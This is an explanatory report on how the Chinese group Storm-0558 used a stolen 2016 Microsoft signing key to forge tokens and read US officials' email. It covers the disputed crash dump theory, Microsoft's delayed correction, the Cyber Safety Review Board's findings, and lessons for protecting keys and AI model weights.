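# The Microsoft signing key stolen by Storm-0558: the crash dump theory, the missing logs, and the lessons for AI model weights in memory

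## Signing keys, crash dumps and access logs

In May and June 2023 a Chinese espionage group, which Microsoft called Storm-0558, read the email of senior United States officials by forging tokens. Tokens are signed statements of identity that Microsoft's mail service accepts in place of a password. The group could forge them because it held a signing key, a secret number that an identity system uses to sign tokens so that other systems accept them as genuine. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts. How it left the company is unknown. Microsoft first suggested that it had leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer writes when a program fails, but later acknowledged that it had found no dump containing the key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the company still did not know in March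 2024 how or when the group had obtained the key. The theft could therefore have happened at any time between the key's creation and the first forged token.

The Board is a panel of US officials and private security experts that reviews major cyber incidents. It put the damage at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Among the organisations were the State and Commerce Departments, three think tanks and four foreign government bodies. The group got into the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, of R. Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, and of Congressman Don Bacon. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and from the State Department alone it downloaded about 60,000 emails. For the British victims the number of stolen emails is unknown. An early count, in Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for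 unauthorized email access* (2023), had been about 25 organisations. (Since August 2024 Microsoft has tracked the group under another name, Antique Typhoon.)

Those figures are small compared with the access the key allowed. Combined with a flaw in how Microsoft's mail system checked tokens, it could open essentially any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it thought the group had limited its use of the key, weighing what it wanted to read against the risk of being discovered.

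### How a signing key makes a token

A signing key has two halves, one private and one public, each a small set of numbers. The identity system keeps the private half secret and uses it to sign. It publishes the public half, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them. When people say a signing key was stolen, they mean the private half.

The token is a short piece of text. In the format Microsoft documents for outside developers, it has three segments separated by full stops. The first is a header, which names the signing method and identifies the key. The second is the body, a set of claims about who the user is, which organisation the user belongs to, which identity system issued the token and which service it is for. The third is the signature. Microsoft warns that tokens for its own services do not always follow this format, but they are signed and checked on the same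 principle.

Suppose an official signs in to read her mail. The following then happens, as Microsoft describes the process:

1. The identity system satisfies itself that she is who she claims to be, and writes the body of a token with her details in it.
2. It signs the token with the private key and sends it back to her browser.
3. Her browser presents the token to the mail service.
4. The mail service reads the key identifier in the header, finds the matching public key in a list that Microsoft publishes, and checks the signature.
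5. If the signature is good and the claims fit the request, the service opens the mailbox.

The arithmetic behind steps 2 and 4 is fairly simple. In RS256, the method in Microsoft's published example, the public half of the key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private half adds a third, *d*. The identity system first boils the header and body down to a single number, *m*, by a fixed public recipe under which any change to the text gives a different result. The signature is then

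*s* = *m*^*d* mod *n*,

that is, the remainder after dividing *m*^*d* by *n*. The mail service does not know *d*. It works out *m* for itself from the text of the token, computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, and compares the two. The pair has the property that they agree if *s* came from *d*. If someone has altered one letter of the body since the signing, they disagree. The security of the scheme rests on the difficulty of working out *d* from *n* and *e*.

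The check shows that the signer had *d*, but not that the signer was Microsoft. A thief who has the private half of the key can write a body naming any user and sign it, and the result passes the same test as a genuine token because its signature is mathematically valid. He needs neither a password nor a code from the victim's phone, since he skips the sign-in (step 1) at which the identity system would ask for them, and changing the password would not shut him out. The mail service did not check whether the identity system had actually issued the token. The Cyber Safety Review Board listed this among the weaknesses of Microsoft's design, and noted that a provider can instead record each token at issue and check against the record.

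A stolen signing key is normally useful for only a limited time, because Microsoft replaces its keys periodically and services reject a key's signatures once its public half is removed from the list they accept. Microsoft was due to remove the 2016 key in March 2021 but put it off. In 2023 the company described the key as "inactive", which was true only in the sense that Microsoft's own systems were no longer supposed to sign with it, while the services that checked tokens still accepted it.

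### Why a consumer key opened enterprise mail

This explains how Storm-0558 could have read Hotmail and Outlook.com accounts, but not how it read State Department email. Microsoft ran an older identity system for consumers and a newer one for businesses and governments (then Azure Active Directory, now Entra), each with its own keys. A consumer key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, a limit called the key's scope.

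Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how the limit broke down in stages. In September 2018, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account, the company began publishing the public keys of both systems in one shared list. An application using that list now had to check each token's signature and also check that the signing key was the right type for the account. Microsoft updated its documentation to explain the second check, but the software libraries it gave developers for handling tokens performed only the first. In 2022 Microsoft's own mail system moved to the shared list. Its developers assumed that the libraries performed both checks and did not add the second themselves.

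The mail service accepted forged tokens without checking that the signing key belonged to the token's issuer. In one such token, the body names a State Department official and gives the department's part of the enterprise system as the issuer, but the header points to the 2016 key, which is a consumer key. The mail service looks up that key's identifier in the shared list, finds the public key, and uses it to verify the signature. In the list as Microsoft now documents it, every key also carries the name of its issuer, and an application should accept a consumer key only if the token's issuer exactly matches the consumer issuer. A service making that comparison would have rejected this token because its issuer is a government department.

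This check was already part of the standard advice from the IETF, the body that sets technical standards for the internet, before the breach. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020) covers tokens of this type and includes a section headed "Validate Issuer and Subject". Jones worked at Microsoft. The mail system moved to the shared list about two years after the advice came out.

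The group used its forged token to get into Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Outlook, where it requested a second token, for Exchange Online, and used that to fetch messages. Microsoft found that a further flaw let the group get new tokens by presenting one that the same interface had issued earlier.

According to Microsoft, enterprise mail began accepting consumer keys only in 2022. If the 2016 key was taken before then, it could already open consumer accounts, but it became much more useful for mail when a mistake let it open enterprise accounts too. Microsoft does not know when Storm-0558 noticed that the key worked on enterprise mail. It speculated to the Cyber Safety Review Board that the group might have found out by trial and error.

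### Crash dumps and the two environments

When a program fails, the cause often lies in its exact state at that moment, which is lost when the program restarts. A crash dump preserves that state. Microsoft describes a dump file as a snapshot of a program and its loaded components at one point in time; the fuller kind also includes a copy of the program's memory. An engineer who opens a dump can read the values the program was using when it failed, much as if the program were paused, but can't resume it. Engineers mostly use dumps to diagnose faults on machines they can't access.

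A program that signs tokens must have the private key in its memory when it signs, unless separate hardware does the signing. A dump of that memory may therefore include the key, depending on the type of dump. Of the types Microsoft lists for Windows, a complete dump records everything in the computer's memory. A kernel dump records only the memory of the operating system's core and drivers, so it omits a key held by an ordinary program. A small dump, at 64 kilobytes, contains little beyond a description of what was running when the machine stopped. There are also small dumps of single programs, and Microsoft says their advantage is that they are easy to send over the internet to technical support.

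Microsoft signed tokens in an isolated production network, here called the signing environment. Staff who worked on production systems had to pass background checks and use dedicated accounts, special workstations and a hardware device to sign in. Microsoft blocked email, conferencing and web research in this environment because malware and phishing arrive by those routes. Engineers examined crash dumps in a debugging environment on the corporate network, so a dump from the signing system would have had to move from one network to the other. The corporate network also required secure sign-in, but it was connected to the internet and people used it for ordinary office work, including email. An intruder who took over an engineer's corporate account would have had all of that account's access.

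Microsoft's policy was that keys should not leave production. Crash dumps were created in production but were useful outside it. Microsoft has said that it did not prohibit moving them out of the signing environment, but does now. Its systems were supposed to strip secrets from a dump when writing it, and credential scanning automatically searched files for stray keys and passwords. Several things therefore had to go wrong together for a key to leak this way. That is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

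### What an access log records

Investigators use logs to find out whether a secret has leaked, and by what route. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), drafted for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a log as a record of events on an organisation's computers, in which each entry describes one event. An access log records who or what read a protected item, and when.

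The institute's catalogue of security controls includes one on the contents of a log entry, which Tarleton State University's *AU-3* restates for the university's own systems. An entry should establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything involved. For a signing key, a useful entry would record that a particular account on a particular server read the 2016 key at 02:14 on 9 May, and that the system allowed it. With a complete set of such entries, an investigator could check every reading of the key for one that should not have happened. Mailboxes on Exchange Online had a log of roughly this sort, and the State Department's copy revealed the intrusion.

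Investigators may have no log of an event because nobody set up the system to record it, or because the log has since been deleted. Organisations usually delete logs after a set time, called the retention period. Tarleton State University's *AU-11* states the aim of keeping logs long enough "to support after-the-fact investigations". That is sensible, but it doesn't specify how long to keep them, because the time needed depends on how late the event is discovered.

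Microsoft gave 15 May 2023 as the start of the intrusion, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it kept for a standard 30 days. The State Department reported the intrusion on 16 June, about 30 days after the published start date, so that date may reflect how long Microsoft kept its logs more than when Storm-0558 got in.

For the theft of the key, the gap is years long. The Board advised cloud providers to log all access to signing keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires, with ten years or more for some especially valuable logs. For a key created in 2016 and cancelled in June 2023, that would have meant keeping every entry from 2016 until at least the middle of 2025. Microsoft had no record close to this, and cited its retention policies to explain why it had no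 logs of the key being taken.

### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who has them can run it. Like a signing key, they must be in a computer's memory during use, and a thief can copy them without removing the original. A developer who found its model running on someone else's machines would have to ask, as Microsoft did in June 2023, how the theft happened and whether any log recorded it.

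## Microsoft's crash dump account and its correction

Microsoft's first posts about the intrusion, on 11 and 14 July 2023, described how Storm-0558 had used the key. Microsoft explained how the group got the key on 6 September, in the same post that explained the flaw in the mail system. The company ran the signing systems, employed the engineers and held whatever logs survived, so outsiders have had to rely largely on its statements. Microsoft had an obvious interest in saying that it had found and closed the hole, so these statements are not neutral evidence. How reliable each one is depends on whether someone at Microsoft had seen the event happen, had worked out that it could happen, or had concluded that it must have happened.

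### The account of September 2023

According to Microsoft, a system that signed tokens for consumer accounts crashed in April 2021 and wrote a crash dump. The dump should have contained no secrets, but a race condition left the key in it, and Microsoft's checks failed to detect it. Microsoft then moved the dump from the signing environment to the debugging environment, where credential scanning also missed the key. Some time after April 2021, Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment. Microsoft concluded that the group had most probably taken the key through that account.

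A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, when nothing in the program forces the order. Suppose that one part of a system strips secrets out of a new dump while another part copies new dumps to a disk. Nearly always the stripping finishes first and the copy is clean. Once in a long while, perhaps when the machine is busy, the copying starts a few thousandths of a second too early and the copy includes a key. Engineers find such faults hard to catch, because the same program given the same input will behave properly almost every time they test it. (The example is invented. Microsoft did not say in the post which two operations were racing.)

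Every step in this story is believable, and Microsoft said it had since corrected the three technical failures. But the wording is misleading. Microsoft introduced the crash with "Our investigation found" and the dump's move with "We found". It stated the race condition, the two missed detections and the compromise of the engineer's account as facts. It hedged only the last step, saying that it had no logs with "specific evidence" of the theft but that this was "the most probable mechanism". A reader would naturally count six observations and one inference. The technology news site The Stack pointed out in April 2024 that the caveat covered only the group's removal of the key. Nothing in the caveat indicated that Microsoft also lacked evidence that the key had been in a dump.

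Some of the six could have been observations only if Microsoft had the dump. When a scan finds nothing, an investigator needs the file to know whether the scan missed a key or there was no key to find. Microsoft may have tested its scanners and learned that they would have missed a key of this sort, but that would not establish that they missed one in 2021. Similarly, an engineer can find the race condition by reading the code, but needs the dump to establish that it put this key there.

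A few readers noticed at the time that parts of the account were weakly supported. An early article in The Stack called it a best guess and noted its vague dates, such as "after April 2021" for the attack on the engineer's account. Most coverage was less cautious. SecurityWeek's *Crash Dump Error* said the dump "contained" the key, and TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* listed six security mistakes by the company that had exposed it. One admirer, later quoted in The Stack, thought Microsoft's post had set a new standard for transparency about incidents.

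### The addendum of March 2024

On 12 March 2024 Microsoft put an addendum at the top of the post and left the original text below it. The addendum's main correction is that Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key. The table compares the two versions and lists the kind of claim that remains given both.

| Step | Microsoft, 6 September 2023 | Microsoft, 12 March 2024 | What remains |
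|---|---|---|---|
| A signing system crashes in April 2021 | The investigation found this | No withdrawal, but no dump with the key has turned up | A reported observation, with no demonstrated link to the key |
| The key is in the dump | A race condition let it in | The race condition had no effect on whether the key could be there | A possibility |
| Checks on the dump miss the key | Stated as fact; fault corrected | No separate comment | An inference, which holds only if the key was there |
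| The dump moves to the debugging environment | The investigation found this; it fitted standard practice | Nothing prohibited it then, so it could have happened | A possibility |
| Credential scanning misses the key | Stated as fact; fault corrected | The scanning technology has limitations | An observation about scanners, an inference about this key |
| Storm-0558 takes over an engineer's account | Stated as fact | Still part of the leading hypothesis | A reported observation |
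| The group takes the key | The most probable mechanism, without logs | Part of a leading hypothesis that no longer mentions a dump | An inference |

In September Microsoft used a race condition to explain how a key could survive in a crash dump that was supposed to have its secrets stripped out. In March it said, in one sentence, that the race condition had affected only whether a dump could leave the signing environment. This change matters because Microsoft gave no other explanation for how a key could survive the stripping. The old text still has a list of completed improvements, and its first item contradicts the March account by describing a fix for the race condition "that allowed the signing key to be present in crash dumps".

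Microsoft also retreated from its claim that the dump had been moved. In September it had written that a particular dump, which staff believed at the time to be free of keys, was moved to the debugging environment, and that this was consistent with its standard debugging processes. In March it explained that it had "intended to indicate" that such moves were not prohibited and therefore could have happened. This is a much weaker claim, because engineers follow a standard process routinely but may never have made a move that was merely allowed. It is also hard to reconcile with the new role of the race condition. If the rules let engineers move dumps out, it is unclear what the fault had to bypass. There may have been an automatic barrier as well as a rule, but Microsoft did not describe one.

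In both places Microsoft presented the change as a clarification, but it made the September post sound more tentative than it was. It summarised the post as stating that the group's access "may have resulted" from a crash dump. The original had no "may" at that point and referred to the time "when the key was leaked to the corporate environment in the crash dump". Microsoft also did not say explicitly whether the sentence about the dump's move was wrong. It might have had records of a real dump from April 2021 and lacked only proof that the key was inside, or it might have inferred the whole sequence of events from what its procedures allowed. The phrase "could have happened" suggests the second.

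The Cyber Safety Review Board also favoured that reading. It wrote that Microsoft had only theorised that such a scenario was technically feasible. The Board placed this feasibility "in the 2016 timeframe", although Microsoft had dated the crash to 2021, and did not explain the difference.

Not all news coverage reflected the correction. TechTarget added a note about the addendum to its article, but SecurityWeek's article was still online in 2026 without one. In June 2024, three months after the addendum, SC Media was still reporting as fact that the hackers had exploited a race condition to steal the secrets. Anyone researching the theft through news reports is likely to find the September version first. The many articles repeating it add no evidence, since they all rely on the same post.

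### Six months without a correction

Microsoft said the points in its addendum were things it had learned since 6 September, but did not say when it had learned them. According to the Board, Microsoft said in a November 2023 interview that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, and that it had found no evidence of a dump containing the key. Customers who read the addendum in March could not tell from it that Microsoft had known the central point for months.

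At the November interview, Microsoft was considering a new or revised post but had decided nothing. When the Board followed up in writing, Microsoft replied that describing how it was considering its public statements would disclose information covered by attorney-client privilege. It said it would keep assessing the post, including whether to update it, "upon completion of the investigation". The privilege claim covered the company's deliberations about the post, not the facts about the dump, which Microsoft had already given the Board. The promise to revisit the post meant little because the investigation had no end in sight. Nine months after the intrusion came to light, Microsoft told the Board that it was still working through its list of 46 hypotheses.

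On 5 March 2024 Microsoft told the Board in writing that it intended to publish an update "in the near future". It published the addendum a week later, 188 days after the original post and eight days before the date on the Board's report. According to the Board, Microsoft did so only after repeated questioning. Fortune (2024), reporting the Board's findings, called the September post misleading.

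Early in the review, Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". This position has some merit. Microsoft had cancelled the key in June 2023 and repaired the mail system by early July, and neither step depended on knowing how the key was stolen. In November it told the Board that the number of victims, the depth of the intrusion and its dates had not changed. It made much the same point publicly in the addendum, saying that its guidance to customers stood and that they had nothing further to do. On this view, the September post was wrong about past events, but correcting it would not have helped anyone protect an account.

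The Board rejected this. It argued that losing a signing key, already serious, is far more serious when the company does not know how it happened, because the company then cannot tell whether intruders can still get in the same way. Government and business customers had relied on the September post to judge the safety of Microsoft's cloud, believing that the company had found and fixed the cause.

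The Board's argument is stronger. The point that customers had nothing further to do applies only to the 2023 intrusion. It does not help a government department decide whether to keep its email with a provider that has lost a key and cannot say how. The crash dump story also set a rough limit on the damage, because an investigator could ask what else such a dump would hold and what else the engineer's account could reach. If the route is unknown, there is no such limit, and the Board left unresolved whether Storm-0558 had obtained other keys and sensitive data. It recommended that cloud providers disclose what they do not know when they first investigate an incident, and that they promptly correct significant errors in their public statements.

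Microsoft later more or less stopped defending the delay. Its vice chair and president, Brad Smith, appeared before the US House Committee on Homeland Security on 13 June 2024. In his written testimony, *Microsoft’s Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* (Smith, 2024), he accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had cited, including the late correction. His spoken answers, given under oath, appear in the committee's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025). Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, asked why the correction had taken six months. Smith said that this part of the Board's report had surprised him most, and that he had asked his staff the same question. They had told him that a hypothesis about the cause had changed over time, but not in a way that would have given anyone "useful or actionable information".

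This repeats the "not material" argument, but as the staff's reason rather than the company's official view. Higgins told Smith that he did not accept the answer as thoroughly honest, and Smith replied that he had said the same thing inside the company. When Eric Swalwell, a Democrat from California, asked what Microsoft would do differently, Smith said that it had updated the post four times, which was "at least one time too few". The post shows only one dated update, from March 2024, so he may have been counting other posts about the intrusion. Smith also called the explanation "a theory, a hypothesis", although in September 2023 Microsoft had published it under the heading of results and told readers that its technical investigation had concluded.

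### The hypothesis that Microsoft kept

By March 2024 Microsoft and the Board agreed that nobody had found a crash dump containing the key, but they described the theory's standing differently. Microsoft wrote in the addendum that its leading hypothesis "remains" that operational errors let key material leave the signing environment, and that Storm-0558 then accessed it in the debugging environment through the compromised engineer's account. The Board wrote that Microsoft had concluded soon after the September post that the crash dump theory was no more probable than other theories, and that Microsoft had not retracted the theory in the addendum.

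Both descriptions can be true, because Microsoft no longer mentions a crash dump in its leading hypothesis. The hypothesis now covers any mistake that could have brought the key into the debugging environment. A dump is one such mistake, and others might be a program writing the key to a log file or an engineer copying a file by hand. A broad hypothesis is always at least as probable as any one of the cases it includes, so it can be the leading hypothesis even if a dump alone does not stand out as an explanation. But in that case a good part of its probability has to come from the other mistakes, and Microsoft did not name any in the addendum. Apart from a general remark about the limits of scanning, its corrections all concern crash dumps, so readers could easily conclude that the company still had a dump in mind.

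Microsoft may have changed its estimate again between autumn 2023 and March 2024. If so, it gave no new evidence to explain the change.

The broad hypothesis is not much better supported than the narrow one. At the end of its review, the Board reported that Microsoft had found neither a dump containing the key nor any other evidence that the key had been moved improperly. Storm-0558 had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an account that could open the debugging environment, so the group could have read the key there if the key was there. That makes the debugging environment a reasonable place to look first, and it may well be why this is the leading hypothesis. But the intrusion is not evidence that the key ever left the signing environment by mistake, which Microsoft has had to assume in every version of its account.

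At the June 2024 hearing, Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said it was still not known how the group had got the key. Smith offered no new explanation in his reply. Microsoft had written in the addendum that its investigations were continuing and that it would publish further updates if they were relevant to customers or the industry. In June 2026, the addendum was still the latest update on the page.

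## The Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry

Most of what the public knows about the theft, beyond Microsoft's own posts, comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, announced on 11 August 2023 that the Board would examine the intrusion and, more broadly, how cloud providers verify users' identities. By then Microsoft had revoked the key and fixed its mail system. It made its submissions to the Board from November onwards. The Board dated its report 20 March 2024 and, according to TechTarget, released it on 2 April.

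### Members, witnesses and powers

President Biden ordered the Board's creation in 2021, on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. The Microsoft review was the Cyber Safety Review Board's third, after reviews of a flaw in Log4j, software used inside many other programs, and of Lapsus$, an international hacking group.

Twelve members took part, eight of them federal officials. The chair, Robert Silvers, came from the Department of Homeland Security, and the other officials came from bodies such as the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. Of the four outsiders, the deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, headed a think tank, and the rest worked for a bank, a telecoms company and a non-profit security organisation.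 None worked for Microsoft or a rival cloud provider. Alperovitch had, however, co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft for some business and gave evidence to the review. Members served part-time. Hamin and Han (2024), in *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, contrasted this with the transport board's full-time commissioners, but thought part-timers had the advantage of knowing what was happening in industry and government. They suggested having some of each.

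CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* calls the review independent. The review was independent of Microsoft but less so of the government, since CISA, the FBI and the NSA each had an official on the Board and were also among its witnesses.

The Board heard from 20 witnesses, counting each organisation as one. They were Microsoft, five other large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Google, IBM and Oracle), four security companies, the Canadian and British cyber agencies, and eight parts of the US government, including the State and Commerce Departments and Congressman Bacon's office.

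They all took part voluntarily, because the Board had no power to subpoena documents or witnesses. The Biden administration had drafted a law to give it that power, but Congress had not passed one. At the June 2024 hearing on the report, Bennie Thompson warned companies that refusing to cooperate with the Board would speed up proposals to strengthen its powers (Miller, 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*). He said he had also heard concerns that publicly questioning Microsoft would make other companies less willing to come forward.

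Microsoft gave briefings and written answers, and the Board thanked it for its full cooperation. But when the company claimed attorney-client privilege over its handling of the September post, the Board could only keep asking. A subpoena might not have helped there, since a company can claim privilege against one too. It could have been more useful for getting the working papers from Microsoft's own investigation into the key.

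### How far the evidence came from Microsoft

The Board's passage on how Storm-0558 obtained the key has eleven footnotes. Ten cite Microsoft's briefings, written answers or web pages. The other, which supports the statement that the group may also have obtained other keys and data, contains only the word "Anonymized". About a quarter of the report's 179 footnotes are anonymized in this way. Readers cannot tell whether the source for such a note is an agency, a company or one person, or whether several notes share a source.

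The Board could check Microsoft's account of how the key was used against evidence that others held, chiefly the State Department, CISA and the FBI, but it had no such check for the theft. It described interviews, briefings and written answers, but no search of Microsoft's systems by its own staff. So the Board was relying on Microsoft's own statement when it wrote that the company had no log of the theft. Microsoft had already said this publicly in its September 2023 post.

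That admission is nevertheless credible. Microsoft had strong reason to produce any log it had, because a log could have settled the crash dump question, on which it later had to correct itself. Its more reassuring statements, such as that it found no sign of an intruder in the signing system, call for more caution because they depend on how thoroughly it searched and which records remained.

The report's dates are also inconsistent. The Board dated the key's cancellation to 24 June 2023, two days before the date it gave for Microsoft's discovery that the group was using the key. The discrepancy has no bearing on the theft, but it suggests that the Board did not always reconcile different witnesses' accounts.

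### Forty-six hypotheses

Microsoft at first assumed that the group had entered the mailboxes with stolen passwords or through compromised devices. On 26 June its investigators found that the group was using validly signed tokens that Microsoft's identity system had never issued. The next day the company gave the incident its highest urgency rating, which meant informing its board of directors. Staff from several security teams then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group could have obtained the key.

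The Board described only a few of these. One was that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it. Another was that the group had access to a quantum computer able to work out the private half of the key from the half that Microsoft publishes. In that case there would have been no theft for Microsoft's logs to record.

Microsoft gave each hypothesis to a team with three tasks: to prove how the theft had happened, to prove that it could no longer happen in the same way, and to prove that Microsoft would detect it if it happened now. For the crash dump hypothesis, the first task requires surviving evidence, such as the dump itself or a record of someone copying it. The second requires only that engineers examine today's systems and confirm that a dump containing a key can't leave the signing environment. For the third, they could plant a dummy key in a dump and see whether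 an alarm goes off. Microsoft could therefore succeed at the second and third tasks for all 46 hypotheses and still not know which one, if any, was true.

This was a sensible way to work, because a company can fix every weakness it can think of without first proving which one was exploited. It also helps explain the September 2023 post, in which Microsoft listed faults it had corrected, although it had not shown that any of them had let the key out. However, the method offers no protection against a route that nobody thought of.

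Microsoft was still working on the hypotheses at the end of the Board's review, and the Board did not report how many the company had ruled out. What it did report was largely negative:

- Microsoft found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system and no evidence of a breach in the perimeter of the signing system.
- Its insider-threat investigation found no evidence that a malicious employee had helped, and the company thought an insider unlikely.
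- It had no logs or other evidence of the key being in a crash dump, or of anyone taking it out of one.

The first of these would fit Microsoft's favoured explanation, that the key leaked by accident into a less protected place, but it would fit equally well with an old intrusion whose traces had disappeared. Microsoft was also still scanning its whole network for copies of the 2016 key when the Board finished. A copy in the wrong place would be the best evidence yet of a leak. Finding none would prove little, since a file on the corporate network in 2021 could easily have gone by 2024.

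Microsoft obtained the malware the group used to sign its tokens. The malware helped to trace what the group had done with the key but did not reveal where the key had come from.

The Board left open whether the group had taken other keys, but its report contains one piece of indirect evidence. After Microsoft cancelled the 2016 key, it saw the group try and fail to make new tokens, then turn almost at once to phishing (sending deceptive messages to trick people into giving up access) to get back into the same mailboxes. A group with a second working key would probably have used it, unless it was holding that key in reserve. By 3 July Microsoft had also replaced other signing keys for both consumer and enterprise tokens, which would have made stolen copies of those keys useless. Replacing the keys would not have protected any other sensitive data the group may have copied.

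### The intrusion of 2021

In trying to explain the theft, Microsoft looked again at an earlier break-in by the same group. In March 2020 it had announced the purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G and networking technology firm, and it completed the deal on 23 April. Microsoft believes that by then Storm-0558 had compromised a device belonging to an Affirmed engineer, chosen for their knowledge of 5G. After the purchase Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account, and the compromised device could then connect to its corporate network.

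The group captured a token that Microsoft's identity system had issued to the engineer and presented it as its own, a technique called token replay. Unlike the 2023 forgery, replay requires no signing key, because the token is genuine. It also gives the thief less access, limited to what that one user could reach until the token expires.

According to the Board, the compromise took place between April and August 2021. The group read documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Microsoft judged that the group was looking for material on identity and on the management of Azure, the company's cloud platform. Microsoft believes the group obtained sensitive authentication and identity data, which the Board did not specify.

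Microsoft thinks this intrusion was probably connected to the one in 2023 because it knows of no other intrusion by Storm-0558 into its network, but it told the Board that it had no direct evidence of a link. The argument is weak because the group has been active since about 2000, and Microsoft could have missed another intrusion, just as it had let a compromised laptop onto its network without noticing.

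The group's interest in identity documents is some evidence that it found the key on the same network, but weaker evidence than it seems. Google's analysts connected at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 with Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The attackers in that campaign wanted to know where the source code for account logins was, which engineers worked on it, and how companies managed the keys behind their login cookies (small files that keep a user signed in). The same analysts linked the group to the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, whose SecurID devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. A group with this history would probably look for identity documents on any network it entered, whether or not the key was there. It might also have learned from the documents how Microsoft's tokens worked, even if it got the key somewhere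 else.

The 2021 intrusion also offers a firmer lesson about acquisitions. Microsoft told the Board that it checks companies it buys for signs of compromise "where applicable", depending on the risk and the terms of the deal, and that its auditors may check again afterwards. These checks missed the compromise of the engineer's laptop. The Board advised large companies to examine acquired firms more thoroughly, and warned that attackers may target a small firm after its purchase is announced but before the deal closes.

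### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Regularly replacing keys, known as rotation, limits the damage from a lost key, but the order of the steps matters. If someone removes a public key from the list that services accept while a system is still signing with the matching private key, services will reject genuine tokens and users can't get in.

Microsoft designed its consumer identity system more than 20 years ago without automatic key rotation. Staff changed the keys by hand, infrequently. The newer enterprise system gained automatic rotation. Microsoft intended to extend this to the consumer system but had not done so by 2023. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation, it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether.

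The 2016 key was due for removal in March 2021, but Microsoft told the Board that unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems had delayed this. Elsewhere in its report, the Board cited the outage as the reason, and it did not explain how the two reasons were related. The consumer system also had no alert to warn staff about aging active keys.

Microsoft suspended key rotation for about two years after it caused an outage. The Board found this troubling, and its concern seems justified. A suspension of a few weeks would have been reasonable, but it is tempting to keep putting off rotation because customers notice an outage within minutes, while an old key causes no trouble until a thief uses it.

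The halted rotation is also the part of the inquiry that depends least on how the key was stolen. If Microsoft had removed the key on schedule, services would have rejected any token signed with it in 2023, whether the thief had used a crash dump, an insider or something else. The key would have been useless even before the 2021 intrusion, which began in April. Under the monthly rotation that the Board proposed as an example, a thief would have had weeks to use the key, but it remained valid for about seven years. Rotation would not have stopped a thief who took the key in, say, 2018 and immediately used it on consumer accounts.

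The Board probably overstated the value of alerts. It listed an alert for ageing keys, along with restoring and automating key rotation, among the measures that would have left the key invalid by 2023. But somebody would have had to act on the alert, at a time when Microsoft had decided that changing these keys was too risky.

### What other providers did

The Board found that after Operation Aurora, the other large cloud providers had redesigned their identity systems to defend against attackers who target keys and tokens.

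Google changed its system to rely as far as possible on *stateful* tokens. It gives each one a unique identifier and records it in a database when it issues the token. A forged token has no entry in the database, so it fails the check even if its signature is valid. Google also shortened how long it accepts tokens that have no database entry, and it rotates keys automatically wherever it can.

Amazon Web Services gives each customer separate secrets for each of its users or roles. The user never sends the secret. Software derives narrower signing keys from it and uses them to sign each request. Each signature authorises only the action requested. Someone who intercepts a request can at most repeat that action, and Amazon designs the system so that repeating it is safe.

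Oracle's cloud requires each customer to have its own pair of keys, and to sign every request with them over an encrypted connection.

One Microsoft key could sign tokens for every consumer account and, because of the flaw in the mail system, for enterprise accounts too. These were *bearer* tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. According to the Board's description of Amazon's and Oracle's systems, a thief who stole one key from either company would have had at most one customer's access.

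This comparison has limits. The Board relied on briefings from the other companies, which compete with Microsoft, and did not report testing those accounts. The services also differ somewhat. The Amazon and Oracle examples concern customers' software sending commands to rented computers, where it is fairly easy to require a signature on each request. Google is the closer match because it also provides mail to both consumers and organisations through a browser.

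The Board recommended eight practices and noted that at least one major provider already used each of them, so each is feasible, though possibly no single provider used all eight. The Board acknowledged that some have limits. For example, a provider's database of issued tokens doesn't help an outside company that relies on the provider's identity system for its own service. Another of the eight is to put proprietary data into genuine tokens as a hidden mark. A forger who doesn't know about the mark will leave it out, which makes the forgery detectable, but one who has studied enough genuine tokens may copy it.

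Nearly all of these practices concern what a thief can do with a stolen key. The exception is isolated key storage. The Board favoured storing keys in devices such as hardware security modules, which are designed to use a key without releasing it. The Board did not report whether Google, Amazon or Oracle could have traced a missing key better than Microsoft did.

### The verdict on Microsoft's security culture

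The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It could reach this conclusion without knowing how the group got the key, which it never established, because the conclusion concerned the intrusion rather than the theft. If Microsoft had retired the key, the forged tokens would not have worked. If the mail system had checked which kind of key had signed them, the group could still have read Hotmail accounts but no State Department email.

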